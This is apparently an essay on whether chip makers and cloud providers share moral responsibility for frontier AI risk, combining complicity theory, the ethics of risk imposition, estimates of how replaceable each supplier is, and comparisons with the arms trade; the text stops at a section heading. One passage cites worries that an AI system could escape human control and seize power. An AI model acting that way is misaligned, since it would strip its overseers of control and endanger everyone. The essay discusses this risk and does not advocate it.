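# The moral responsibility of chip and cloud suppliers for frontier AI

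## Why might chip and cloud suppliers share responsibility for frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Companies that do this work, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are called AI labs. Labs need enormous amounts of computing power, or compute, and they mostly get it from other firms, which make the chips, build the data centers and rent out the machines. Those firms do not design the labs' models or decide when to release them. Whether they are still responsible for some of what the labs do is a question about complicity, the responsibility a party bears for contributing to a wrong that someone else commits.

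### From chip to model

Engineers train a model by running large amounts of text and other data through it and repeatedly adjusting the billions of numbers inside it until its outputs improve. The finished model uses more compute each time someone sends it a request. Both training and answering requests require simple arithmetic on a huge scale, which ordinary processors do far too slowly. Labs therefore use AI accelerators, chips designed for this arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPU. They cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI, ranks them as the most important physical input to training and deploying AI. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes data centers that house tens of thousands of accelerators and explains that many labs rent them because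 of the upfront cost.

The supply chain begins with firms such as ASML in the Netherlands, which build the machines that print circuits onto silicon. A company such as Nvidia designs a chip, and a contract manufacturer, almost always TSMC in Taiwan, fabricates it and packages it with memory. The memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. The packaged chips go into servers and the servers into racks, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, by the think tank IAPS. Builders construct the data centers that hold the racks. The last suppliers in the chain are the cloud providers, which rent out the servers. These are the hyperscalers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and the neoclouds, newer firms such as CoreWeave that mainly offer accelerators.

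Some companies fill several of these roles. Google designs accelerators, rents them out and trains its own frontier models. When it trains those models, it acts as a lab and has a lab's responsibility for them. Heim and colleagues observe that the most advanced AI research happens at the hyperscalers or in partnership with them, citing OpenAI's collaboration with Microsoft as an example.

### The charge against the labs

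Some people believe that the labs are imposing a risk of catastrophe on everyone else. They worry, for instance, that an AI system could escape human control and seize power, or help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists prominent people who have voiced concern about such dangers, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and several heads of labs.

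In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) compares a lab chief deciding whether to release a new model with a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening drawbridge. The jump would save the passengers five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks the passengers first, whereas the lab chief, Häggström writes, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives may be at stake and has no reliable figure for the odds.

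Suppliers may share responsibility because no lab can train a frontier model without compute. Heim and colleagues argue that compute providers should have legal obligations and ethical responsibilities. They compare providers to airlines, which must check passengers' identities and turn some away, and to banks, which must keep records and stop illicit flows of money. Their argument rests more on what providers are able to do than on guilt. A cloud provider can detect a large training run and cut it off, so it should help regulators, just as an airline must help with security though it has wronged no one. To call a supplier complicit goes further, because it means the supplier took part in the wrong.

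### What makes a supplier complicit

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin give the most detailed account of complicity in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). Katz (2023) reports their minimal conditions in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*. The accomplice's act must contribute causally to the principal's wrongdoing, and it must be voluntary and not accidental. The accomplice must also have believed, or had good reason to believe, that the principal was doing or planning wrong and that the act would contribute to it. Anyone who meets these conditions, even barely, needs a moral justification for the act, and may have a good one. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, gives the example of humanitarians who provision a warlord because people would otherwise starve. Doing so contributes to a wrong but may still be the lesser evil.

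Beyond that minimum, complicity comes in degrees, and several factors matter most for suppliers. Causal contribution is the help the supplier gives. It matters less as causal distance grows, meaning that more independent decisions by other people come between the supplier's act and the harm. This distance is greater for a maker of chipmaking machines than for the cloud provider on whose servers the model trains. Essentiality is how much the customer's project would be delayed, shrunk or stopped without this supplier. Knowledge means knowing both that the customer is doing wrong and that one's own goods help. Shared purpose is the extent to which the supplier wants what the wrongdoer wants, beyond wanting to be paid.

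Lepora and Goodin's scheme covers those four. It does not list benefit and power to prevent separately, though both influence ordinary judgments. In *Complicity*, Bazargan-Forward (2017) imagines someone who supplies a gun for a robbery in return for a quarter of the loot. Most people would think worse of that supplier than of one who took a flat fee. Power to prevent is close to what Lepora and Goodin call reversibility, meaning whether the contributor can still withdraw the help. A cloud provider can cut off a customer in the middle of a job much more easily than a chipmaker can recall a chip.

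The summary of their book condenses the scheme into a formula:

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

CB is the accomplice's blameworthiness. RF, the responsibility factor, combines voluntariness with knowledge. BF is the badness of the principal wrong, CF is the weight of the contribution (how essential, close and reversible it is), and SP is the shared purpose. Nobody has units for these quantities, but the formula's structure is still informative. RF multiplies everything else, so a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint bears no blame for helping the robbers. SP is only added, so a supplier that sells purely for money and would hate to see the harm happen can still bear considerable blame if it knows enough and contributes enough. BF multiplies CF, so a modest contribution to an immense wrong may count for more than a large contribution to a petty one.

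Suppliers can reply that if they refused to sell, a competitor would make the sale and nothing would change. Philosophers disagree about how much this excuses. Christopher Kutz, in his book *Complicity* (2000), discusses the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945, in which a thousand aircraft took part. The same number of people would have died if one bomber had stayed at home, so every crew member could truthfully claim to have made no difference. Kutz concludes that people who intentionally participate in a wrong are accountable for it "independently of the actual difference" they make (quoted in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*). The legal philosopher John Gardner replies in *Complicity and causality* (2007) that nobody can be an accomplice without making some difference to how the wrong comes about.

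Katz takes a middle position, using the case of a measure that needs three votes and gets four. No single vote was necessary, but each was part of the set that passed the measure, and each voter helped cause the result. The chip seller's causal role is even clearer, because its chips trained the model and the competitor that would have replaced it supplied nothing. Willing competitors do, however, make the seller's contribution less essential. Lepora and Goodin call a contribution essential if the wrong could not have happened without it in any similar situation, and potentially essential if that is true only for some of the ways the wrong might have happened. When competitors are ready to step in, the seller's contribution is at most potentially essential.

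Katz was writing about shoppers, and concedes that one purchase among millions contributes so little that the charge of complicity may have hardly any force. Chip suppliers cannot claim that their contribution is so small. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that several steps in making AI chips have fewer than three suppliers. Kutz's principle, however, applies only to people who intentionally take part in what others do, and Katz finds it hard to see an ordinary purchase as taking part. An ordinary sale seems no different, so the principle applies more strongly to a lab's partners than to a firm that only sells it parts.

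### If the labs do no wrong

A supplier can be complicit only if a lab it supplies wrongs someone. Bazargan-Forward explains that in law, an accomplice's liability is derivative. It depends on the principal's liability and arises from the accomplice's own intentional help. Under vicarious liability, by contrast, a commander may be liable for what subordinates do without having done anything wrong.

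Some people who dispute the charge against the labs distrust the talk of catastrophe. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI companies fend off regulation by flooding public debate with possible future risks, whereas cigarette makers did so by sowing doubt about the evidence. Others accept that the danger is real but think the risk is worth taking. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would not halt AI development if the chance of human extinction were below 2 percent, because AI might also save humanity from other threats. If Aaronson is right and the risk is below 2 percent, that risk does not make it wrong to build frontier AI or to supply its developers. Häggström judges the present risk to be well into double-digit percentages and puts the burden of proof on the developers.

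Bazargan-Forward's own theory makes a supplier's responsibility less dependent on the lab's. On this theory, the person who hands over the gun is directly liable for culpably doing something that risked causing an armed robbery, not merely because the robber is liable. Applied to compute, this would mean that a supplier has to justify its own conduct. If a lab honestly misjudged the danger of a model while its cloud provider knew better, the lab's innocence would not excuse the provider.

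### A wrong before any harm

The wrong that the labs allegedly commit is imposing a risk, so they can commit it even if no catastrophe occurs. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (Smith 2024) begins with a person who plays Russian roulette on someone who is asleep. The chamber turns out to be empty and the sleeper never learns of it, but the player has surely violated the sleeper's rights. Yet making toast doesn't violate a neighbor's rights, even though it also carries a minute chance of starting a fire that kills them.

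Smith gives two reasons why drawing the line at some level of probability fails. First, if a Russian roulette player chooses at random from a hundred thousand revolvers, only one of which has a bullet in it, the chance of death is below one in half a million, but a bystander could still justifiably use force to stop the act. Second, if a landowner dumps poison in a river, with a one-in-a-million chance of harming each of a million people downstream, no individual is in much danger, but the chance that somebody is harmed is nearly two in three.

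The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk suggests treating freedom from imposed risk as a prima facie right, one that holds unless something overrides it. It must often be overridden for ordinary activities such as driving to be possible. Part of the justification may be reciprocity, in that people may endanger others by driving because others may do the same to them, and the arrangement benefits those it puts at risk. The labs' defenders would likewise have to show that the people who bear the risk of frontier AI also stand to gain on fair terms. Consent is harder to apply because, as Häggström grants, giving every individual a veto would stop almost any large engineering project. He asks instead for informed democratic consent, which he does not think the labs have.

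Suppliers therefore can't defend themselves by saying that nothing has gone wrong so far. If the labs wrong people by endangering them, that wrong is already happening, and so is any complicity in it. The risks also accumulate. Häggström points out that if every lab accepted a 2 percent chance of extinction with each release, extinction would be more likely than survival after a few dozen releases. A chipmaker that sells to all the labs contributes to this combined risk, whereas each lab is responsible for its own models.

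### Arms dealer, neutral utility or co-venturer

A supplier's duties depend on what kind of business it resembles. An arms dealer sells a dangerous product to a buyer who will decide how to use it. On this model, accelerators are weapons, or at least dual-use goods (products with both harmless and seriously harmful uses), and the seller's main duties come before the sale. It must find out who the buyer is and what the end use will be, meaning what the final holder will do with the product. It must guard against diversion, the passing of goods to a user or use that the seller or the law did not allow. It must also obey export controls, the laws that forbid or license sales to certain countries, buyers or uses, and refuse to sell to a buyer from whom it expects grave harm. After a proper sale, the buyer is mainly responsible for how the product is used.

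A neutral utility, such as an electricity company or a telephone network, serves every lawful customer on equal terms and does not ask what they will use the service for. It must provide reliable, secure service and comply with lawful orders to hand over records or cut somebody off. A power company would do wrong if it disconnected a household because it disliked the family's plans. On this model, a cloud provider would also do wrong if it turned away a lab that had broken no law, and setting limits on AI development is the job of legislators.

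A co-venturer shares an undertaking's risks, gains and aims rather than just selling to it. In Lepora and Goodin's terms, such a party moves from contributor toward co-principal, like a getaway driver who never enters the bank but shares responsibility for the robbery because he has adopted the gang's plan. For as long as the venture lasts, a co-venturer must keep track of what its partners are doing, use any influence it has to make the work safe, and withdraw if it cannot. One company may fit different models in different dealings, as a hyperscaler would if it rented servers to thousands of ordinary businesses on standard terms and also held a large stake in a single lab.

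## How indispensable is each supplier, from chipmaking machines to cloud?

Market share is only a rough guide to how essential a supplier is, because how easily it can be replaced also depends on its rivals' spare capacity. Even a firm with 10 percent of a market could be hard to replace if its rivals had no idle factories. The best evidence comes from China, because US export controls have cut its AI companies off from several leading suppliers at once. Their progress since then gives some idea of what a lab can do without those suppliers, but not of how much each one matters separately.

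### Lithography, fabrication and memory

To make the densest chips, a factory projects circuit patterns onto silicon with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose very short wavelength allows very fine lines. ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines. The nearest substitute is an older machine that uses deep-ultraviolet light. A factory can draw fairly fine lines with one by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra pass takes time and adds defects. China is trying to build its own advanced lithography machines. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) predicts that it probably won't have them until after 2030.

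If ASML stopped selling machines, though, the labs would not feel the effect for a long time. Chipmakers would keep printing chips with the machines they already own for as long as they could get parts and repairs. The labs would notice only when the chip factories failed to expand.

TSMC fabricates nearly all the accelerators sold outside China and packages many of them. Samsung and Intel also own EUV machines and could in principle take over. But engineers lay out a chip for one factory's process, so moving it elsewhere means redoing much of the design and then waiting while the new factory's staff learn to make it reliably. The move would probably take one to three years. Neither Samsung nor Intel has spare capacity on TSMC's scale.

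Huawei, China's leading designer of accelerators, has already had to do without TSMC. It relies on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which can't pack transistors as densely. According to Somala and Bye, Huawei tries to make up for this with bigger chips, which cost more and have more defects, and plans to wire 8,192 of them into a single system, whereas Nvidia connects 72 in a rack with extremely fast links. Huawei also intends to stack layers of circuitry, but its accelerators won't have that feature until 2030.

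SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked chips that feed data to the processor. If one of them stops supplying a buyer, the other two are the nearest substitutes. But switching takes time, because a chip designer has to test the new maker's memory with its own processor. Samsung spent more than a year getting one generation of HBM accepted by Nvidia.

Doing without all three is much harder. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply that year, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's, since its processors also do less with each gigabyte. Epoch AI estimates that the HBM gap will narrow to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese production grows.

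### Nvidia and its rivals

Nvidia's chips provide more than half of the world's AI compute, but Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and AMD's GPUs are serious substitutes. According to Epoch AI, Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mostly in its own TPUs.

Software is a large part of why labs depend on Nvidia. Engineers tune the low-level programs that run a model to one kind of chip, and much of that work has to be redone for another. Anthropic has gone furthest in reducing this dependence. The prospectus it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public described a software layer that spreads work across Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips. Building it took "years of significant investment" (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026). A lab that had written everything for Nvidia would probably need a year or more to move its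 main work, even if the chips were available.

OpenAI is now making a similar move. In *AI: Google's TPU Moment*, the technology commentator Michael Parekh (2026) relays reports that the company plans to buy TPUs, and notes that it has advertised for an engineer to lead the adaptation of its frontier models to them. It also has arrangements for chips from AMD, Amazon, Cerebras and Broadcom. Oracle will rent out TPUs from 2027, making it the first major cloud provider other than Google to offer them. According to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, OpenAI had also committed to spending roughly $600 billion on Nvidia servers through 2030, so it is adding suppliers while keeping Nvidia.

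These alternatives all depend on TSMC and the same three memory makers, as Nvidia does. If a few labs wanted to leave Nvidia, Google couldn't double its TPU output without first securing factory time and memory that other designers also want. But if Nvidia withdrew from the market altogether, it would free a great deal of both for Google, Amazon and AMD. That makes Nvidia less essential than TSMC over several years, though perhaps not over one.

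### Huawei as a substitute

Chinese labs have another alternative in Huawei's chips, and DeepSeek has gone further with them than most. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), DeepSeek already handles substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950. In a two-hour sample, half of all requests got the beginning of an answer within 277 milliseconds, and text then arrived at about 138 tokens (word fragments) per second. DeepSeek has published the code for anyone to use, which should help other labs switch faster.

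That evidence is about running a finished model, which is easier than training one. There is less evidence about training. Tom's Hardware reports that a Huawei-led team says it post-trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek model on at least 1,000 of Huawei's older Ascend 910C chips. Post-training refines a model after it has learned from its main body of data, and it usually needs far less compute than that earlier training.

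Analysts disagree about how good the Chinese software tools are. Epoch AI described them in one analysis as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicted that Chinese developers would keep training with Western chips whenever they could get them. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, call Huawei's tools mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on them by 2028 or even 2027. They had examined the newer chip and DeepSeek's recent code, so their judgment of the current tools is probably more accurate. Even so, the switch will have taken a very capable lab several years, which is slow for this industry.

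Huawei's greater problem is quantity. Somala and Bye estimate that it will produce 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia, and that its best chip does about a seventh as much work as Nvidia's B300. Together, those gaps leave Huawei with roughly 1/25 of Nvidia's total compute. They expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030.

The shortfall is visible at one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that its capacity equals 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye calculated how much power the computers could draw from the number and size of the cooling units in satellite images, then inferred which chips were inside from Huawei's sales over time. The estimate ranges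 widely, from 36,000 to 141,000 chips, but even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

Outside China, Huawei is hardly a substitute for Nvidia yet. Shilov reported in September 2026 that Huawei had put off selling its chips worldwide (*Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). But on November 30 it began renting computing clusters to foreign customers, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). A lab that Nvidia turned away could now ask to rent computing from Huawei, but it would compete with Chinese customers for already scarce chips.

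### Clouds, buildings and power

By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent early in 2024. Neoclouds, Chinese companies, labs that own their machines and others owned the rest. The market is concentrated, but no single cloud provider has a position like ASML's, and the five companies don't rent out all of their compute.

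The nearest substitute for a cloud provider is another cloud provider. Many of them, especially neoclouds, rent out the same Nvidia chips, so a lab can move its work without rewriting much of its code. A lab that uses Amazon's Trainium chips or Google's TPUs would find it harder to leave, because it may have to change chips as well as providers.

Anthropic's dealings show how quickly a lab can add a provider. It was already renting from Amazon, Google and Microsoft when it signed a series of deals with SpaceX between May and October 2026, for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. One of the contracts lets either side leave on 90 days' notice, according to inter.capital, an investors' site that cites SpaceX's prospectus. That is very short beside ASML's four years or more.

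Finding a replacement in those three months may be hard. Demand for accelerators still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's overview of the chips. Anthropic also warned investors that its cloud suppliers, which are also its competitors, could "prioritize their own compute needs". A large customer may therefore have to wait until somebody builds more capacity.

Cloud firms also depend on construction firms and power companies. No builder dominates worldwide, and a cloud firm can usually replace a contractor within months. A site with enough electricity is much harder to find, because the local grid company is often a monopoly and a new connection or power plant can take years. Anthropic has started leasing data centers more directly, through partners that secure the land and power and manage the buildings. But power and buildings can't make up for missing chips. China has abundant energy,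 but Cottier and Bye still expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

### Power, distance and knowledge

The suppliers that are hardest to replace tend to be the furthest from what a lab does. A rough measure of this causal distance is the number of decisions others make after a supplier's sale. After ASML sells a machine, a chipmaker decides to make accelerators with it, a designer decides whom to sell them to, a cloud provider decides to rent them to a lab, and the lab decides to train and release a model. After the cloud provider rents out its servers, only the lab's decision remains. If the harm comes from somebody misusing the model, everyone, including the lab, is one decision further from it.

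| Supplier | Rough time to replace | Decisions before a lab releases a model | What it can know of the end use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | More than four years | Four | Which chipmaker has each machine |
| TSMC | One to three years | Three | Which designer ordered each chip |
| Memory makers | About a year for any one of them | Three | Which accelerators use the memory |
| Nvidia | A year or more for an unprepared lab | Two, or one if it sells to the lab | The buyer, and the lab behind the largest orders |
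| Cloud providers | About three months, longer in a shortage | One | Which lab is renting, and how much |
| Builders and power companies | Months for a builder, years for a powered site | Two, or one if the lab is the tenant | The tenant and the amount of power |

This makes it awkward to assign responsibility. ASML could hold back the whole industry, but it doesn't know which of its machines will print the chips for a particular training run. A cloud provider knows who its customer is and can observe at least how much compute the customer uses, but the customer may be able to switch to another provider.

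Some companies in the middle of the chain don't fit this pattern. Nvidia is hard to replace and also knows a good deal about its customers. It can say how much OpenAI will spend on its servers through 2030, so it can't claim not to know who uses them. Google both designs chips and provides cloud services, which gives it the power of an upstream supplier and the closeness of a downstream one, so it can't excuse itself as either replaceable or distant.

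The number of steps between a supplier and a lab also matters less when everyone can predict the decisions in between. ASML doesn't know which lab will benefit from a given machine, but it can be nearly certain that some of its machines will print accelerators that frontier labs will use. How much this general knowledge matters depends on the accusation. ASML could not have foreseen one lab's recklessness with one model, though the lab's cloud provider might have. But if building frontier AI at all is wrong, as some critics believe, ASML knows enough to foresee that its machines will contribute to that wrong.

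### How much delay could a supplier cause?

Suppose a lab gets 60 percent of its chips from one chipmaker and would need 18 months to replace it. The lab also rents 10 percent of its computing capacity from a cloud firm that it could replace in two months. These figures are invented. A first estimate of what each supplier could cost the lab is the share it provides multiplied by the time needed to replace it:

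Chipmaker: 0.60 × 18 months = 10.8 months of work

Cloud firm: 0.10 × 2 months = 0.2 months of work, or about six days

A month of work here means the computing the lab could do in a month at full capacity. By this measure, the chipmaker could set the lab back 54 times as much as the cloud firm could. The delay to any one model also depends on how long its training takes. If a run needs six months at full capacity and the lab has only 40 percent of its chips, the run will take 15 months, nine months longer than planned. Losing the cloud firm would delay the same run by about six days.

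The estimate overstates the loss the chipmaker could cause, because the lab would keep the chips it had already bought. Suppose the lab had planned to double its capacity steadily over the 18 months, with 60 percent of the new chips coming from this chipmaker. The shortfall would grow from zero to 60 percent of the lab's present capacity, averaging 30 percent over the period. The lab would lose 0.30 × 18, or 5.4 months of work, which is half the first estimate but still 27 times the loss the cloud firm could cause.

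On the day the chipmaker refused to sell, however, the lab would lose nothing, while the cloud firm could switch off a tenth of the lab's computers that evening. The chipmaker could not stop the lab from doing something dangerous within the week, but the cloud firm could if the job was running on its servers and the lab had no room for it elsewhere.

A small supplier can also matter more than its share suggests when the market is tight. If every other provider were booked up for a year, the lab would need 12 months to replace the cloud firm and could lose 1.2 months of work, six times as much as before.

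### Would someone else sell anyway?

A supplier's claim that a competitor would make the sale if it refused is true only if the competitor has a comparable product, has some to spare and is willing to sell it. An ordinary cloud provider with a small share of a lab's business can often make this claim accurately. Nvidia has a harder time making it while chips are scarce, because its rivals already have customers for what they make. A lab that Nvidia turned away would have to outbid one of those customers or wait.

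The proposed sales to China are a good test of how easily Nvidia could be replaced, since Huawei is the competitor people usually have in mind. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The think tank was arguing for keeping export controls, but Somala and Bye's estimates also suggest a large gap. They put Huawei's newest chip at half the performance of an H100, so Huawei's output of 1.5 million chips for the year would equal about 750,000 H100s. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100 and has more memory, so three million H200s would provide roughly four times as much computing power as Huawei's output. Other suppliers could therefore replace only some of the chips Nvidia would sell.

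The defense is stronger when the buyer can get the same chips another way. Chinese companies also rent computers abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian article citing figures from the *South China Morning Post*, puts this capacity at the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Nvidia would achieve little by refusing to sell to a lab if it sold freely to the lab's cloud provider.

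Scarcity also gives Nvidia a partial defence. If there is a queue for chips, those refused to one lab will go to the next buyer, so refusing reduces the total danger only if that buyer is safer. But the queue also means that refusing costs Nvidia very little, so it can't argue that it would be giving up a fortune for nothing. And unlike a small seller, a dominant one with a queue can ask the same of every customer, because most have nowhere else to go.

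The defense also gets stronger over time. After DeepSeek was cut off from the chips it wanted, it put its own engineers to work on making Huawei's usable. Shan and Patel describe the arrangement as a trade in which each supplies what the other lacks. Analysts expect Chinese chips to take over most of the home market, according to *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* in *Tom's Hardware*. A refusal that would delay a Chinese lab by years today may delay it by months in the 2030s, partly because refusals push Chinese companies to develop alternatives. The delay could be very valuable if safety research caught up in the meantime, but worth little otherwise.

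Even if the prediction is true and a rival would step in at once, the supplier that made the sale would still have helped to cause what followed, as in Katz's example of the four votes. The supplier might reply that the rival would have been worse.

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams describes George, a chemist who badly needs work and is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he declines, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with more zeal. If only the consequences count, George should accept. Williams objects that each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves, beyond what we let others do. A supplier that says its replacement would be worse is in George's position, but George would slow the research down, and the supplier has to show that it also behaves better than its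 replacement would. A chip company that ships as fast as it can and asks no more questions than its rivals cannot show this.

So a supplier's choice matters less when others can replace it, but the supplier is still to blame, and being replaceable can change what it ought to do. The cloud firm in the example could delay the lab by about six days if it refused, and asking it to go bankrupt for that would be too much. Asking it to give up an ordinary profit would be reasonable if it knew the lab was about to do something terrible.

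## Are AI chip sellers like arms dealers?

In January 2026 the Trump administration was moving to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the plan crazy in an interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos. "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea," he said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Nvidia argues that America gains when Chinese AI runs on American technology. Amodei mocked that argument, adding that it was like bragging that Boeing had made the missile casings.

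Nvidia was one of Anthropic's biggest backers at the time, as TechRadar pointed out, and Anthropic runs its own models partly on Nvidia's chips. Amodei was therefore objecting to one buyer, not to chip sales in general.

In April, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the remark to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who replied, "Comparing AI to anything that you just mentioned is lunacy." Patel then tried enriched uranium, which has both peaceful and military uses, and Huang called that "a lousy analogy". He argued that the same could be said of memory chips or electricity, and that China can make AI chips for itself. He also thinks that if Nvidia abandons the Chinese market, the developers there, about half the world's total by his count, will build on Chinese hardware and spread it abroad. At Stanford in May, he said that a billion people have Nvidia GPUs and that he recommends them to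 his own children, according to Tom's Hardware.

Most of those billion people presumably own graphics cards for ordinary computers, not data-center chips like the H200. China can make AI chips, but not nearly enough to replace the ones Nvidia would sell.

Amodei's comparison of selling AI chips to selling nuclear weapons is an exaggeration, since an H200 chip can't destroy a city. But most arms dealers don't sell nuclear weapons either, and selling chips is more like the ordinary arms trade.

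### When is it wrong to sell weapons?

In George Bernard Shaw's play *Major Barbara* (1905), the arms manufacturer Andrew Undershaft needs an heir who will keep "the true faith of an Armorer", which means selling to anyone who offers an honest price, "without respect of persons or principles", whether burglar or policeman. His wife, Lady Britomart, would sell cannons only to people whose cause is just and refuse foreigners and criminals. Cusins, the professor of Greek who takes over the business, rejects both rules and says he will sell to whomever he pleases. Undershaft warns him that once he owns the firm he will never do as he pleases again.

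Huang told Patel that Nvidia gives American labs the first chance to buy its new chips, and "if they don't have enough money, we even invest in them." That is closer to Lady Britomart's rule of selling arms to people whose cause is just than to the armorer's faith, though Huang's preference is for American buyers. Among those buyers, Nvidia is closer to the armorer, who sells to anyone who pays. Huang said anyone could order a single graphics card or $100 billion worth of equipment, and that he never sells to the highest bidder. In their discussion, a customer's place in the queue depended on when it ordered and whether its data center was ready, and neither man mentioned what the customer planned to do with the chips.

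The philosopher James Christensen defends a limited arms trade in *Weapons, Security, & Oppression* (2015). Everyone has a right to physical safety, he argues, so states must protect their citizens, and they cannot do that without weapons. Universal disarmament would not remove this need, because some states would secretly keep their arsenals or rebuild them later. Countries that cannot make good weapons themselves have to buy them, which they can do only if someone is allowed to sell them.

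The same right to safety limits the arms trade in two ways. First, some weapons are wrong to sell to anyone. Nerve gas drifts far from the battlefield and landmines keep killing for years after a war, so both kill people who are not legitimate targets. Christensen reasons that if nobody may use such a weapon, nobody may sell it. Second, other weapons are wrong to sell to regimes that oppress their own people or attack other countries. A state that arms such a regime becomes complicit in its crimes.

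Governments sometimes defend arming a repressive ally by saying that it will help protect their own citizens from terrorists. Christensen replies that they would have to show that the sale makes their citizens safer, that the citizens are owed this extra safety, and that there is no acceptable alternative. Even then, he says, a state's duty is only to protect people by permissible means, just as someone who is late for a friend's wedding may not race through red lights to get there.

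He also has practical answers for those who say the regime will buy its weapons elsewhere. An additional seller drives down the price, so the regime can afford more. The seller's weapons may be better than its rivals'. And a country that sells to a regime can't persuade other countries not to.

The argument about price is weak for chips now, because Huawei already has more orders than it can fill and would not need to cut its prices if Nvidia returned. The other two arguments apply well. Huang himself says that Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips because they are better. The United States has also pressed the Netherlands and Japan to keep their most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. That is harder to ask for while an American company sells China the finished chips.

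### How governments control arms exports

The main international agreement is the United Nations' *Arms Trade Treaty* (2013). It binds governments, which decide what companies may export. China joined in 2020. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and runs its own licensing system.

Suppose a company wants to sell 5,000 rifles to another country's interior ministry. Under Article 6 of the Arms Trade Treaty, the company's government must refuse if the sale would break a UN arms embargo or another international obligation. It must also refuse if it knows at the time of the decision that the buyer would use the rifles for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. This knowledge requirement is hard to meet because few buyers disclose such plans.

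If Article 6 doesn't forbid the sale, Article 7 requires the government to assess whether the rifles would help or harm peace and security, and whether anyone could use them for serious violations of human rights or the laws of war, for terrorism or for organized crime. The government must then consider whether something could reduce these risks, such as a joint program with the buyer's government. It must refuse the sale if an "overriding" risk remains, though the treaty doesn't define "overriding".

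The rifles might also end up with someone else. Article 11 requires the exporting government to assess the risk of diversion, and the government may investigate the companies involved or demand more documents. The usual document is an end-use certificate, in which the buyer states who will use the goods and for what. Many certificates include a promise not to re-export the goods without permission. IANSA, a network of groups that campaign against gun violence, lists these promises among the measures that apply after shipment, along with on-site inspections and certificates that confirm delivery.

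If the exporting government learns something new after delivery, the treaty encourages it to reconsider its approval but does not require it to. If it discovers that someone has diverted the rifles, it must act, for example by warning other countries or opening an investigation. It can also send inspectors to check that the ministry still has all 5,000. The United States has made such visits since 1990 under its Blue Lantern program, according to *Post-shipment On-site Inspections* (Bromley, Héau and Maletta, 2022). These checks can cover essentially all American military exports, whereas some other countries inspect only certain weapons and risky buyers. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2021) counted at least eight other countries that had carried out one or more inspections.

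The Belgian research group GRIP (2021) found that most EU countries include end-use certificates in their export licenses but that few check whether buyers keep to them. This is a serious gap. Bromley and colleagues cite an analysis by Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons found in war zones, showing that most of the diversions it could fully document happened after shipment. Inspections could catch some of these cases, but they require money, staff and the importing country's consent. Their benefits are also hard to demonstrate because nobody can count the diversions that the threat of inspection prevented.

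Risk assessments often fail to stop arms sales because governments want the sales to go ahead. *Responsible business conduct in the arms sector* (2022), by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, uses the war in Yemen as its main example. UN investigators found that some airstrikes by the coalition fighting there were indiscriminate and might be war crimes, but governments kept approving arms exports. The Working Group explains that governments depend on arms companies for their own defense, want the jobs, and use weapons sales to win allies. Vague terms such as "overriding risk" give them wide discretion to approve exports. Courts rarely stop the exports. A French appeals court ruled that it could not review export licenses because they were part of foreign policy, and Dutch and Spanish courts held that human rights groups had no standing to challenge them.

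A license is therefore weak evidence that an arms sale is morally acceptable.

### Arming a rival and supplying a lab at home

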